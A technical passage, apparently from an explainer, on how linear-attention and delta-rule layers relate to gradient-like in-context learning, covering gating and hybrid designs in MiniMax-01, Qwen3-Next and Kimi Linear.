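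Each linear rule produces one matrix that the layer can apply to any query, and the dual form covers all of these rules. With the delta rule, the stored error signals $\beta_t (v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)$ depend on earlier tokens but not on the query, so the demonstrations no longer contribute independently of each other.

The last token is a small exception. In these models it usually updates $S$ before reading from it, so its own key and value enter the matrix. With a gate, it also sets the last $\alpha_t$, which multiplies everything stored before it by a number that depends on the test input. This rescaling is like division by $Z(q)$, except that the gate doesn't depend on the demonstrations' keys. Many designs also have an output gate, which multiplies each entry of the output by a number computed from the current token. This changes what the layer reads out for that token but not what it has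 learned from the others.

Large models have adopted these layers in combination with other kinds. MiniMax-01, which the Chinese company MiniMax released in January 2025, uses a form of linear attention in seven of every eight layers and softmax attention in the eighth. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, mixes layers in the same proportion as Qwen3-Next and gives each feature of the key its own decay, which amounts to a size penalty with a different strength for each column of $S$.

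The keys and values a linear layer stores in such a model may come from a softmax layer below it, and pretraining determines what they contain. So even if the linear layer takes an exact squared-error step, it may not be learning the task in the prompt, because the values may not encode the demonstrations' labels.
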